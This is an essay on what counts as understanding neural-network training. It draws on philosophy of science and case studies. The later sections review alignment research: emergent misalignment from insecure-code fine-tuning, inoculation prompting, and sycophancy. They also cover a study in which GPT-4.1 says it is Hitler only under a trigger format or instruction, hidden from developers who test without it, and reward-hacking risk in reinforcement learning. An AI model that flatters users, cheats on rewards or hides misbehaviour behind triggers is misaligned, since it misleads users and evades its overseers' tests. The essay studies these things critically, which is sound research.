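The computer scientist Judea Pearl separates these two kinds of prediction in his ladder of causation. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the ladder, sorts questions into three levels:

- Association, written P(y | x), concerns what one observation tells us about another. A customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss.
- Intervention, written P(y | do(x)), concerns what happens if we act. Past sales alone can't tell a shop what will happen if it doubles the price, because customers will react to the new price.
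- Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a case that has already turned out otherwise. Someone whose headache stopped after an aspirin may ask whether it would have stopped anyway.

A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those below it, but not necessarily those above it. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proved that data from one level almost always leave questions at higher levels open.

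Questions about training fall into both schemes, though not in the same order:

| Question about training | Pearl's level | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| The loss has just spiked. Will this run fail? | Association | Predicting |
| What loss will we get if we train a model ten times larger? | Intervention | Predicting |
| If we change the data now, will the model stop memorising? | Intervention | Intervening |
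| Which recipe gives nearly every run the property? | Intervention | Designing |
| Would this run have learned the other rule from different starting weights? | Counterfactual | None of the three |

Biderman and colleagues put designing last, but it belongs on the middle level of Pearl's ladder. The developer needs an intervention x for which P(property | do(x)) is close to 1, and she can find one by trying different interventions in turn. Bareinboim and colleagues put reinforcement learning on the same level, and it also finds good actions by trying them. Explaining why one particular run turned out as it did belongs at the top of Pearl's ladder, but Biderman and colleagues leave explanation off their list because they consider it the goal.

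The two orders also rank different things. Pearl ranks questions by the information they require, so anyone who can answer questions at one level can also answer those at lower levels. Biderman and colleagues rank achievements, and someone can achieve a result without being able to answer any other questions about it.

Researchers can test many counterfactual questions about training by repeating a run with one change. Suppose half of all runs develop a fault, whether or not the developer filters the data. The filter may have no effect on any run, or it may prevent the fault in every run that would have had it and cause it in all the others. The fault rate is the same in both cases. A drug trial with such a result could not distinguish these possibilities, because nobody can go back and withhold the drug from a patient who took it. A developer can repeat the same run without the filter, keeping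 the seed and the order of the remaining data, and see what changes.

### Sciences that cannot intervene

Geologists explain the extinction of the dinosaurs by an asteroid impact. Few people would deny that this explanation adds to our understanding, even though nobody was there to forecast the extinction and nobody can redirect it or produce it on demand.

The philosopher Carol Cleland argues in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* that hypotheses in such fields are accepted or rejected mainly for how well they explain the evidence, rather than for successful predictions. According to her 2012 essay on the teaching site SERC, researchers propose several explanations for puzzling traces of the past, then look for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one explanation accounts for better than its rivals. For the extinction of the dinosaurs, one such trace was a thin layer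 of clay, found in many parts of the world, with far more iridium than usual. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids.

If Cleland is right, understanding does not require the ability to intervene or to design. Whether it requires prediction is less clear. Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, objects that her conclusion depends on too narrow a view of prediction. The impact hypothesis implied that there should be a large crater of the right age, and geologists later identified one in Mexico. Biderman and colleagues give a similar example from evolutionary biology. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. He inferred that a moth with a long enough proboscis must exist to pollinate it, and more than four decades later someone found the moth. Both predictions concerned evidence that already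 existed but nobody had found, rather than future events.

Historical sciences can also answer questions about interventions that nobody can carry out, such as whether the dinosaurs would have survived if the asteroid had missed. On Woodward's account, an explanation must answer questions about what would happen under an intervention, whether or not anyone can carry it out.

This defence is weaker for theories of training. A geologist has a good excuse for not testing a hypothesis by intervening, but a researcher can retrain a small network with little compute. If people have repeatedly tried and failed to use a theory to change how small networks learn, that counts against the theory. Outsiders who study a commercial model are closer to the geologist's position, because they usually have only the finished weights or the model's answers.

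### A rule we know exactly

Forecasts can fail even when we know everything about the process. In the logistic map, a standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), we start with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly apply the rule

x → 4x(1 − x)

(The 4 is one choice of a parameter.) To see what happens to a small error, write x as sin²θ. Then 1 − x is cos²θ, and the rule gives

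4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ)

Each step doubles the angle and therefore any error in it. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to 2³³ × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 0.86, after 33 steps. Since x lies between 0 and 1, a forecast that far ahead is useless. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten steps.

Someone who follows this derivation understands the system very well, including why forecasts of it fail. Kellert's *A Philosophical Evaluation of the Chaos Theory "Revolution"* calls chaotic behaviour "manifestly intelligible" despite its apparent disorder. Several kinds of prediction still work. We can forecast the next few steps accurately. We can also forecast long-run frequencies. From almost any starting value, about 20 percent of the steps fall between 0 and 0.1, but only about 6 percent fall between 0.45 and 0.55. Finally, we can predict the effect of changing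 the rule. If we replace the 4 with a 2, x settles at one half.

### Runs that depend on their seed

Training can be just as sensitive at the start. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained an image network up to a chosen point, made a slightly altered copy, and then trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight at the beginning led them to different solutions. The researchers measured the loss along the straight line between the two sets of final weights and found that it rose in between. Reordering the units of one network to match the other did not remove this rise, so the networks probably differed in more than the order of their units.

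The sensitivity faded quickly. When Kwok and colleagues made the same changes 0.5 percent of the way through training, the barriers were much lower. After the halfway point, changes had to be about a tenth the size of the starting weights to have an effect. The pattern was less consistent in fine-tuning, where longer pretraining made the outcome more sensitive to small changes in some language models.

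The comparison with the logistic map is imperfect. The distance between the two networks did not grow exponentially, and both ended with similar accuracy, so it could be possible to forecast accuracy even if a forecast of the weights would fail. Also, unlike a weather forecaster, who can't measure the starting conditions exactly, a developer has the seed on record and could in principle compute the outcome exactly by carrying out the run. But a forecast that uses less computation than the run has to rely on approximations, and training may amplify their errors.

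For a property that depends on the seed, the best forecast before the run may therefore be a probability. A better forecast may become possible soon after the run starts, once small changes no longer affect the outcome. Zhao and colleagues conclude that extrapolating to larger models requires forecasting both the chance that a run succeeds and how well successful runs perform. On one of their tasks, counting, average accuracy across all runs fell as models grew over some size ranges, while the average among successful runs kept rising.

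Biderman and colleagues could accept all of this. They expect theories of training to be approximate, and they note that thermodynamics, quantum mechanics and genetics use statistics to deal with chance. But accepting it would leave them with a weaker claim than the one they make, namely that an explanation of training must imply something we can check in cases it was not built on. This could be the frequency of an outcome, a trace in old checkpoints or the effect of a changed recipe, and it does not have to be the result of a particular run.

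### Good for one purpose, poor for another

Whether a theory of training is good enough also depends on what it is used for. The philosopher Wendy Parker argues in *Model Evaluation* (2020) that we should ask whether a scientific model is adequate for a particular purpose. The answer depends on what the model represents, who uses it, by what method and in what circumstances. Very accurate equations can be useless for explanation if they are too complex for their users to see what matters. A crude model can predict well if its errors cancel out.

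Either version of the Chinchilla formula would be adequate for checking whether a training run like Chinchilla's is on course, but at most one can be adequate for deciding how to allocate a hundredfold increase in compute, because the two versions imply different allocations.

Health researchers face the same problem. *Generalised linear models for prognosis and intervention* (2019) recommends that they state a model's purpose from the outset, because predicting an outcome and estimating the effect of a treatment require different models. For example, a model that relies on something measured after treatment is of little use to a doctor choosing a treatment. Similarly, the loss after 10,000 updates may predict very well whether a run will fail, but a developer can't use it to choose the training data, because she has to do that before the run starts.

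Other theories have different strengths. The theory behind μP guides design but doesn't predict what a model will learn. The deep linear network explains why plateaus occur, though it can't be used to predict when they will occur in a language model.

Parker also distinguishes a model that succeeds once from one that is very likely to succeed whenever people use it in a certain way. Training twenty models and keeping one that passes is adequate in the second sense, as long as the recipe's success rate stays near 20 percent. If the rate falls to 2 percent at a larger size, twenty runs have only a one-in-three chance of producing a success, and the developer could not foresee this from the procedure itself.

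## When control is mistaken for comprehension

A developer can reliably change a model's behaviour without knowing what caused it. If she trains twenty models and keeps one that passes her test, she is unlikely to claim that she knows why it passed. She may be more tempted to claim this when she has a method that works every time. Suppose a model flatters its users, and she changes the training data so that the next one doesn't. She may conclude that she has found out why the first model flattered people. But her change could have counteracted the cause without removing it, as paracetamol lowers a fever without treating the infection behind it. Or it could have made all the model's answers curt, removing the flattery along with any other friendliness.

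She has learned how this one change affects the flattery. On Woodward's account that is a small part of an explanation, and the mistake is to treat it as the whole explanation.

### Eclipses and sheep

Forecasts can mislead in the same way. In the first millennium BC, Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses of the Moon from a pattern in their records, in which eclipses recur after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years and 11 days. We now know that an eclipse happens only when the Moon is full and near one of the two points where its tilted orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. The Moon goes through 223 full moons in 6,585.32 days and returns to the same crossing point 242 times in 6,585.36 days, so after that time both conditions hold again.

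People can use the cycle without knowing this. But the two periods don't match exactly, and in the remaining 0.04 days the Moon moves about half a degree relative to the crossing point. After about 70 or 80 repetitions, the Moon misses the Earth's shadow and that series of eclipses ends. An astronomer who knows about the shadow can calculate when this will happen, but someone who knows only the cycle would expect the series to continue forever.

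Animal breeding offers a case of control. The breeder's equation is

R = h²S

where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h² is the heritability of the trait. Suppose a farmer's sheep average 60 kilograms and he breeds only from animals that average 65. If h² is 0.4, then R = 0.4 × 5 = 2, and the next generation should average 62 kilograms. He can estimate h² by comparing the weights of parents and offspring, without knowing that genes exist.

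The equation predicts only the change in weight. Genes that affect weight may also affect fertility, and to forecast that side effect the farmer needs the genetic covariance C between the two traits. The expected change in fertility is CS/V, where V is the variance of weight. If V is 100, fertility falls by half a unit when C is −10 and rises by half a unit when C is +10, although the sheep gain 2 kilograms in either case. Dairy farmers ran into this problem when decades of selection for milk yield also made many herds less fertile.

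### What the history supports

Biderman and colleagues think AI research is repeating a pattern from other fields, in which practical success hid the lack of an explanation. Their examples are medicine before germ theory, behaviourist psychology and early aviation, but the history only partly supports their claim.

They write that early doctors optimised treatments without causal models of disease. Doctors did have causal models, such as bad air or an imbalance of bodily fluids, but these were wrong. A partly correct idea could also be enough to prevent deaths. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, who suspected that particles from corpses caused disease, made the doctors in a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The ward's death rate fell from about 11 percent in 1846 to about 1 percent in 1848, well before most doctors accepted germ theory.

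Scurvy would be a better example for Biderman and colleagues. The British navy almost eliminated the disease after 1795 by issuing lemon juice, and many people thought the juice worked because it was acidic. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, which are just as acidic but contain much less vitamin C. Steamships had made voyages shorter, so hardly anyone noticed the difference until scurvy broke out on polar expeditions. Some doctors then concluded that fruit juice had never been the cure and blamed tainted meat. The navy had controlled the disease for decades, but nobody knew which property of the juice mattered, so nobody could foresee that the substitute would fail.

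Behaviourism fits less neatly, because B. F. Skinner rejected explanations in terms of inner states on principle. In his view, successful control of behaviour could not hide a gap in understanding. His methods still failed in ways that his theory gave no reason to expect. Keller and Marian Breland, who had studied with Skinner and trained animals commercially, reported in 1961 that raccoons rewarded for dropping coins into a box began to rub the coins together instead, much as raccoons handle food. The rubbing increased even though it delayed the reward.

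The Wright brothers flew in 1903 using tables of lift and drag from their own wind tunnel. Physicists worked out a usable theory of lift over the next fifteen years or so. Biderman and colleagues tell this story and add that flight became predictable engineering only with that theory. But an earlier theory had been worse than none, and the Wrights were right to trust their tables. A rule based on Newton's picture of air as separate particles makes lift proportional to the square of the sine of the wing's angle. At 5 degrees, it predicts about one thirty-sixth of the lift that modern thin-wing theory predicts.

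LeCun's reply to Rahimi and Recht, that working devices usually precede their theory, suits this case and suits steam engines even better. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water from mines in 1712. In 1824 Sadi Carnot asked whether there was any limit to how much such engines could improve, and his answer became one of the foundations of thermodynamics. In its modern form, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

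1 − T_cold/T_hot

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C this is 1 − 303/373, or about 19 percent, whatever the design of the valves. So the engines did prompt the theory, which counts against Biderman and colleagues' view that a focus on performance is a major obstacle to it. But for more than a century the people who built the engines could not have said where improvement would stop.

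The history also does not show that control always leads to a theory. Surgeons have used general anaesthesia since 1846, and it is now very reliable, but scientists still disagree about how it produces unconsciousness.

### Locating a fact and changing it

A version of this mistake occurs in research on language models. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and researchers want to know where it stores this fact. They can use a method called causal tracing, in which they add noise to the model's representation of "Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answers correctly, then restore the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings back "Paris", that layer seems to store the fact, and it seems the natural place to edit to make the model answer "Rome".

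Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing shows which layer is best to edit in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), and found that it did not. They point out that many studies had checked claims about where a behaviour is located by editing that place and seeing whether the behaviour changed. A successful edit does not show whether stronger tracing results go with better edits, whether the edited place is necessary for the behaviour, or whether editing another place would work better.

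*Does Localization Inform Editing?* examines whether knowing where a model stores something tells us where to edit it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) takes up the converse question of whether a successful edit is evidence of where something is stored. A small example suggests why that evidence is weak. Suppose a model computes its output as a × b × c × x, with all three weights equal to 1. We can double the output by doubling a, b or c. Each edit works perfectly, but none shows that the weight we chose is where the model stores the size of its output. A large network has many more places where a well-chosen change would have the same effect.

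### Reading without steering

Researchers can also find out what a model represents and still fail to control it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2, a small Google model, about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and real ones, with 50 of each. From the fifth layer on, a simple classifier could use the model's activations to distinguish the real things from the invented ones without error. The model still often made up an answer.

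If the model has an internal signal that Norlandia is invented, strengthening that signal should make it refuse to answer. Galeone and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for invented and real things and added it while the model was responding, but the model refused less often. They built another direction from the output weights of cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately". This direction also separated the two groups, and it lowered the rate of invented answers from about 70 to about 40 percent.

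Refusals had a separate direction, about 83 degrees from this second one, where 90 degrees would mean the two were unrelated. The refusal direction worked well for making the model decline but poorly for telling real things from invented ones. A developer who used it to stop the model from making things up could easily mistake it for the model's representation of what is real.

For one other behaviour, the same direction worked for both reading and steering. The model always wrapped data in formatting marks unless told not to. The direction distinguished wrapped from unwrapped output, and adding it removed the marks every time, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. Galeone and colleagues tried to use the angle between directions to predict which behaviours could be steered, but it didn't work.

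*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) examines a pattern in human gambling, where people tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of shares they hold, than after one they have settled. In a newer Gemma model, a direction computed from 756 pairs of prompts distinguished open from settled outcomes, including in prompts written later by a different model. Walsh and Barkett then steered the model along this direction while it chose a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. Steering towards "settled" raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs and steering towards "open" raised it by 12, but the median change was zero in every case.

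If the model's choices depended on this direction, pushing it in opposite directions should have moved the bets in opposite directions, but it didn't. This is limited evidence against such a dependence, because the model's bets had not followed the human pattern, so there may have been no such effect to steer, and Walsh and Barkett report steering at only one layer. Their results give no sign that the model uses the variable when it bets, but they can't rule it out.

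### Explanations of untrained networks

An interpretability method can produce a convincing account even of a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested a very large number of small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, 5 percent of tests pass by chance if there is no real effect, so 1,000 tests produce about 50 false discoveries.

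The paper does the same with BERT. It gives all the weights random values, feeds the network 300 film reviews, and trains a classifier on the activations to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The classifier does better than chance. One likely reason is that even random weights turn different words into different activations, so a review containing "terrible" can still be distinguished from one containing "wonderful". The classifier has found a pattern that was already in the reviews and is preserved in the activations.

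Other researchers have had similar results with more elaborate tools. The paper reports that sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features in untrained language models, and that methods that intervene on a network's internals can also produce explanations of random networks. Intervening therefore does not guarantee that researchers avoid this problem. A large network has so many possible pathways that a researcher can often find one that fits a chosen explanation.

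The remedy is to run the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and see how much of the result remains. Researchers who study training can do this easily, because the first checkpoint of any run has random weights. If a method "finds" a circuit before the first update, training can't have produced it. The paper calls this a low bar, and a method that passes this test may still pick out one of several explanations that fit the trained network equally well.

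### Four tests

These failures suggest four questions to ask about any account of a behaviour that someone claims to control:

- Does it say when the method will fail? Those who credited the acid in lemon juice could not foresee that limes would fail.
- Does it say what else the method will change? The breeder's equation leaves out fertility.
- Does it say whether the method will work elsewhere? A heritability that a farmer measured in one flock may be wrong for another, or for the same flock after years of selection.
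- Which rival account does the evidence exclude? A classifier that works on random weights hasn't excluded the possibility that the pattern is only in the data.

An account of how training produces behaviour has to predict an experiment's result before anyone runs it. A developer with enough time can learn by trial where a training recipe works, but a list of those results only describes the recipe in more detail.

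The four questions also need to be asked about an explanation of the behaviour itself. We understand very well why OpenAI's hidden additions to users' prompts changed DALL-E 2's pictures. We can even predict odd failures. When users asked for a person holding a sign with writing on it but didn't specify the words, some of the signs displayed the added words. But this explains only the fix and not why the model drew mostly white men in the first place, so we have no explanation of that behaviour to test.

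### A recipe with a partial explanation

Inoculation prompting is a harder case, because its developers do offer an account of the behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model on data that contain an unwanted trait without teaching it the trait in general. The developer adds an instruction to show the trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. In a simple example, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but often still used capitals.

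Tan and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment, the broadly malicious behaviour that fine-tuning on insecure code can cause. They added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. This almost eliminated the broad misalignment for three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. Suppose that, in a single choice, the model gives probability p to an answer with the trait. The loss is −log p, and the push towards the trait is the slope of this loss, which has size 1 − p when we measure the model's preference in log-odds. Without the instruction, p might be 0.01 and the push 0.99. If the instruction raises p to 0.9, the push is only 0.1. Preventative steering, which adds a persona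 vector during training, relies on the same idea.

In a discussion under the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project recalls an earlier explanation, that a model which misbehaves on request is still obeying and so doesn't learn to disobey. The method has stayed the same, but this person now thinks it works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training doesn't strengthen a bad persona.

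### When inoculation should fail

The newer account implies that an instruction can protect a model only if it brings out the trait. In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found across four settings that instructions that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training also protected better.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested this claim on traits that no instruction could reliably bring out. One was writing in a cipher the model had never learned, and another was hate speech, which the model refused to produce. Inoculation prompts were among the worst methods in these tests, as the account implies. Riché and colleagues then trained a small set of extra weights to express the trait, attached them during fine-tuning and removed them afterwards. This suppressed the unwanted trait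 in all three difficult cases, so suppression seems to depend on the trait being present during training, not on how a request is worded.

The account works less well for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false claims. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports an experiment with questions about greatest common divisors. Some instructions reduced the models' agreement with wrong answers by as much as 55 percentage points. But under every condition, the models genuinely corrected the user in fewer than 0.6 percent of cases. Instead they refused, gave no usable answer, or objected and then kept the user's number. The amount of sycophancy an instruction brought out beforehand only weakly predicted how well it worked. We can use the account to predict when the push towards a behaviour will be weak, but not what a model will do instead.

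### What else inoculation changes

Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write secure code" could make an inoculated model misaligned again, although it asks for the opposite of the behaviour in the training data. Their account had not led them to expect this. They also found that inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish weakened its use of capitals, for reasons they could not identify. Inoculating a smaller open model against Spanish did not have this effect.

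In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied the first problem with a dataset that mixed 90 harmless answers matching Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, with thousands of ordinary ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 said its name was Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the same formatting as those 90 examples. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of the ten rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without that instruction, but the rate was close to 100 percent when it was present. The rate was also substantial under the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A developer who tested the models only without such instructions would have thought the problem was solved.

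The original account gives no way to tell which prompts are dangerous, but later work has made some progress. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) measured how similar a model's activations under a new prompt were to its activations during inoculated training. For emergent misalignment, this similarity had a rank correlation with the rate of misaligned answers of 0.89 in one model and 0.77 in a larger one. The correlations for similarity between the prompts' texts were only 0.67 and 0.51. For a model inoculated against capital letters, text similarity did not help predict the behaviour at all. The side effect is therefore partly predictable, but Kwon and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational, because they did not change the activations to see whether the behaviour changed too.

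A later variant has the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses a made-up token to mark the context in which bad behaviour is allowed. Mentioning the token in a prompt raised the rate of misaligned behaviour on one set of tests from 0.21 to as high as 0.51. The behaviour often came back even with prompts stating that this context did not apply.

### Whether inoculation works elsewhere

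Inoculation prompting has worked as a method in models beyond those first tested. Tan and colleagues reproduced their results on emergent misalignment in two other models. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that the method lowered emergent misalignment from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent in three 6.9-billion-parameter models, two of which had been pretrained on text selected to encourage good behaviour.

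The most demanding change was from fine-tuning on fixed examples to reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues had left open whether the method would work there. According to Riché and colleagues, a team at Anthropic found that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in the company's production training. Reinforcement learning also adds a new risk, because a model invited to cheat in its instructions will try cheating more often, and training may then reward the cheating.

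Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated the insecure-code experiment with weaker models, but an instruction that described general misalignment did not protect them. This could be chance, since they ran only one seed per condition. But in Tan and colleagues' experiments too, prompts that mentioned "malice" worked better than prompts that mentioned only "evil", and nobody has derived that difference from the account. People have learned where the recipe works mainly by trying it.

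### A rival account of inoculation

Riché and Warncke propose a different reason why the trait disappears. If every training example contains the same sentence, the model may learn to show the trait only when that sentence is present, which they call conditionalization. Any fixed sentence would have this effect, whether or not it describes the trait, and the model would seem to have lost the trait because the test leaves the sentence out.

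Tan and colleagues had already trained models with a placebo as a control. The placebo, a coding instruction that closely resembled a successful one but did not mention any errors, did not reduce emergent misalignment. This result counts against conditionalization as the whole explanation, at least for GPT-4.1. The study of the three 6.9-billion-parameter models also found that relevant instructions worked better than placebos. Part of the protection remained even when the instruction was present during the test, which conditionalization can't explain.

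*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* provides the evidence on the other side, from seven repeated set-ups. In some of them, an irrelevant sentence also suppressed a trait, though in the Spanish experiment irrelevant sentences made the traits generalise more. Riché and Warncke also replaced the fixed instruction with thousands of rephrasings, which keep the meaning but remove the fixed pattern. With insecure code, this eliminated the reduction in misalignment. If the instruction's meaning alone had caused that reduction, rephrasing should have made little difference.

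The Hitler experiment also favours conditionalization. An instruction to adopt an unexpected character mentions neither Hitler nor his life, so it can hardly have supplied most of the trait in advance. Yet after training with this instruction, the trait was suppressed when the instruction was absent and appeared almost every time it was present, as expected if the model had learned to connect the trait with the instruction. Comparing each inoculated model with the original model under the same instruction could distinguish the rival accounts more clearly. The two models should behave alike if the instruction left little to learn, whereas the inoculated model should show the trait much more if it learned a conditional habit.

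Both processes probably contribute, and Riché and Warncke say they can't determine how much of the effect comes from each. So the account of inoculation predicts fairly well when the method will fail but predicts side effects poorly, and only the simplest version of the rival account has been ruled out.

### When control is evidence

Someone could object that this asks too much, because a method that keeps working across different models, data and tests is probably based on an idea that is right in some important respect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) goes further and defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve practical goals, including better control. This definition makes control part of understanding. Goodfire's intentional design rests on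 a similar view, since it measures interpretability by what developers can produce with it.

A calculation shows how strong the reply can be. Suppose we give an account a 20 percent chance of being right. A correct account passes a given test 95 percent of the time, and a wrong one passes half the time by luck. After one success, the probability that the account is right is

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.32

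Passing varied tests is much stronger evidence than passing similar ones. After five successes in independent tests, the probability that the account is right is 0.86. But if the five tests use the same model and nearly the same prompts, a wrong account that passes one will tend to pass them all, so the probability stays close to 0.32.

The reply is right about accounts that predict the result of each test. Riché and colleagues' extra weights are good evidence in this sense, because if inoculation works by supplying the trait, weights could do it where words could not. But the calculation doesn't apply to a recipe that makes no such predictions. The success of such a recipe gives us no reason to prefer one explanation of it over another. Even Sharkey and colleagues' definition requires the control to come from knowledge of mechanisms, which excludes a recipe found by trial and error, however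 reliable. The early successes of inoculation prompting could not have been strong evidence for its developers' first theory, since a project member could give up that theory without explaining away any of those successes.

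## How to choose between explanations that fit the same results

An experiment can favour one explanation over another only if the two give its result different probabilities. Suppose we think one explanation of a behaviour is twice as likely as its rival, and both gave a 95 percent chance to the result we observed. By Bayes's rule, the first explanation is still twice as likely as the second. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), describes the argument that no amount of data can settle the choice, because the content of a theory goes beyond anything we can check by observation. A common response is to add criteria such as simplicity or generality.

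Research on neural networks has the same problem. Lee and colleagues complain that several features can each appear to influence one behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the true cause. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two teams that published contradictory explanations of the same model, both of which looked valid. The model had learned a small algorithmic task of combining operations, such as finding the single rearrangement of five objects that has the same effect as two others carried out in turn.

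In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation and tested it with a method called compact proofs, which meant turning the explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. Trying all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements gives the exact accuracy, so an explanation is only useful here if it gives a good guarantee with less computation. The third explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks, in a third of the time it takes to try every pair. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. So explanations that seemed equally good can differ in how much they let us prove about a network's accuracy. But nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

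### Kuhn's five criteria

Thomas Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), named five criteria that scientists use to choose between an established theory and a new one:

- Accuracy: its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: it contradicts neither itself nor accepted theories of related matters.
- Scope: its consequences extend far beyond what it was designed to explain.
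- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it reveals new phenomena, or unnoticed relationships between known ones.

Kuhn warned that these criteria do not settle a choice mechanically. People can reasonably disagree about how to apply each one, and the criteria often conflict. Copernicus's system, which put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits, was no more accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with other accepted theories, because the explanations of falling stones and water pumps required a stationary Earth. Copernicus's system was simpler in one sense, since it needed one circle per planet to explain the rough pattern of its motion and Ptolemy's needed two. But calculating a planet's position took about as much work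 in either system.

Kuhn adds that nobody would have later improved the accuracy of the new astronomy if Kepler or someone else had not had other reasons to prefer it. In the study of training, which is a young field, the fitted formula for induction heads describes language models far more accurately than the theory of deep linear networks does, but the linear theory explains more about why learning has plateaus and sudden rises. A researcher who always chose the more accurate account would drop the linear theory before anyone had a chance to improve it.

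A fixed rule for combining the criteria can fail even in a small example. Suppose accuracy ranks three theories in the order A, B, C, simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and scope ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so a majority vote produces no winner. The philosopher Samir Okasha used the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to show that no rule meeting certain reasonable conditions can always turn such rankings into one overall ranking. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* replies that this result doesn't threaten science if we take seriously the role Kuhn gave to personal judgement. A rule could also avoid Arrow's result by taking into account how much better one theory is than another, but then someone has to decide how much extra simplicity makes up for a given loss of accuracy.

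Kuhn described the criteria as values, and *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to that word. Two people can hold opposite values without either being wrong, but if they disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong. This distinction matters when we prefer a simple explanation of training. We may prefer it because it is easier to work with, which is a matter of what we want. If we prefer it because we think it is more likely to be true, we are making a factual claim that needs evidence.

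Biderman and colleagues adopt Kuhn's list but split consistency into internal and external. They conclude that most AI research can't be judged by this list, because the research doesn't produce theories meant to make accurate predictions in a variety of experiments.

### New predictions or patches

Kuhn's criteria compare theories as they stand. The philosopher Imre Lakatos also looked at how theories change over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he judged whole research programmes, which are series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims. A "protective belt" of further assumptions surrounds the core. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and change the belt. Lakatos thought this was often reasonable, and that astronomers had been right to keep Newton's theory for decades even though Mercury's orbit did not fit it.

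A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something new and surprising, and some of these predictions come true. Newton's theory met this standard when Edmond Halley used it to predict where and when a comet would return, and the comet appeared as predicted. A programme is degenerating if its new versions make no new predictions, or only false ones. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose supporters explained only afterwards why the first socialist revolution had happened in industrially backward Russia.

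One example is the claim that training favours the simplest rule that fits the data. In Li and colleagues' parentheses experiment, weight decay favoured the nesting rule at one network depth and the counting rule at others, so a defender of the claim has to say that depth determines which rule is simpler. This preserves the claim, but so far it only explains a result that was already known. It would be progress if someone could measure how simple each rule is for an untested kind of network and use that to predict which rule the network would learn.

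Wang and Murfet's learning coefficient is an attempt at such a measure, and its record is mixed. Models moved towards counting and nesting as Wang and Murfet had predicted, but for nesting the coefficients did not change as the derivation required. By Lakatos's standard, the programme deserves some credit, but it would lose that credit if researchers answered every failed derivation only with a new excuse. Judgements by this standard are never final, because a degenerating programme can recover.

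### Two lists made for neural networks

Simon and colleagues call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics" and set seven requirements for it. It should be:

- fundamental, starting from the basic rules of training and eventually explaining any assumptions it makes along the way;
- mathematical, making unambiguous quantitative statements;
- predictive, with claims that simple, repeatable measurements can check;
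- comprehensive, covering the training process, internal representations and final weights in a single picture;
- intuitive, preferring simple insight to technical complexity;
- useful, for example by reducing trial and error over settings, helping to design datasets and supporting work on safety;
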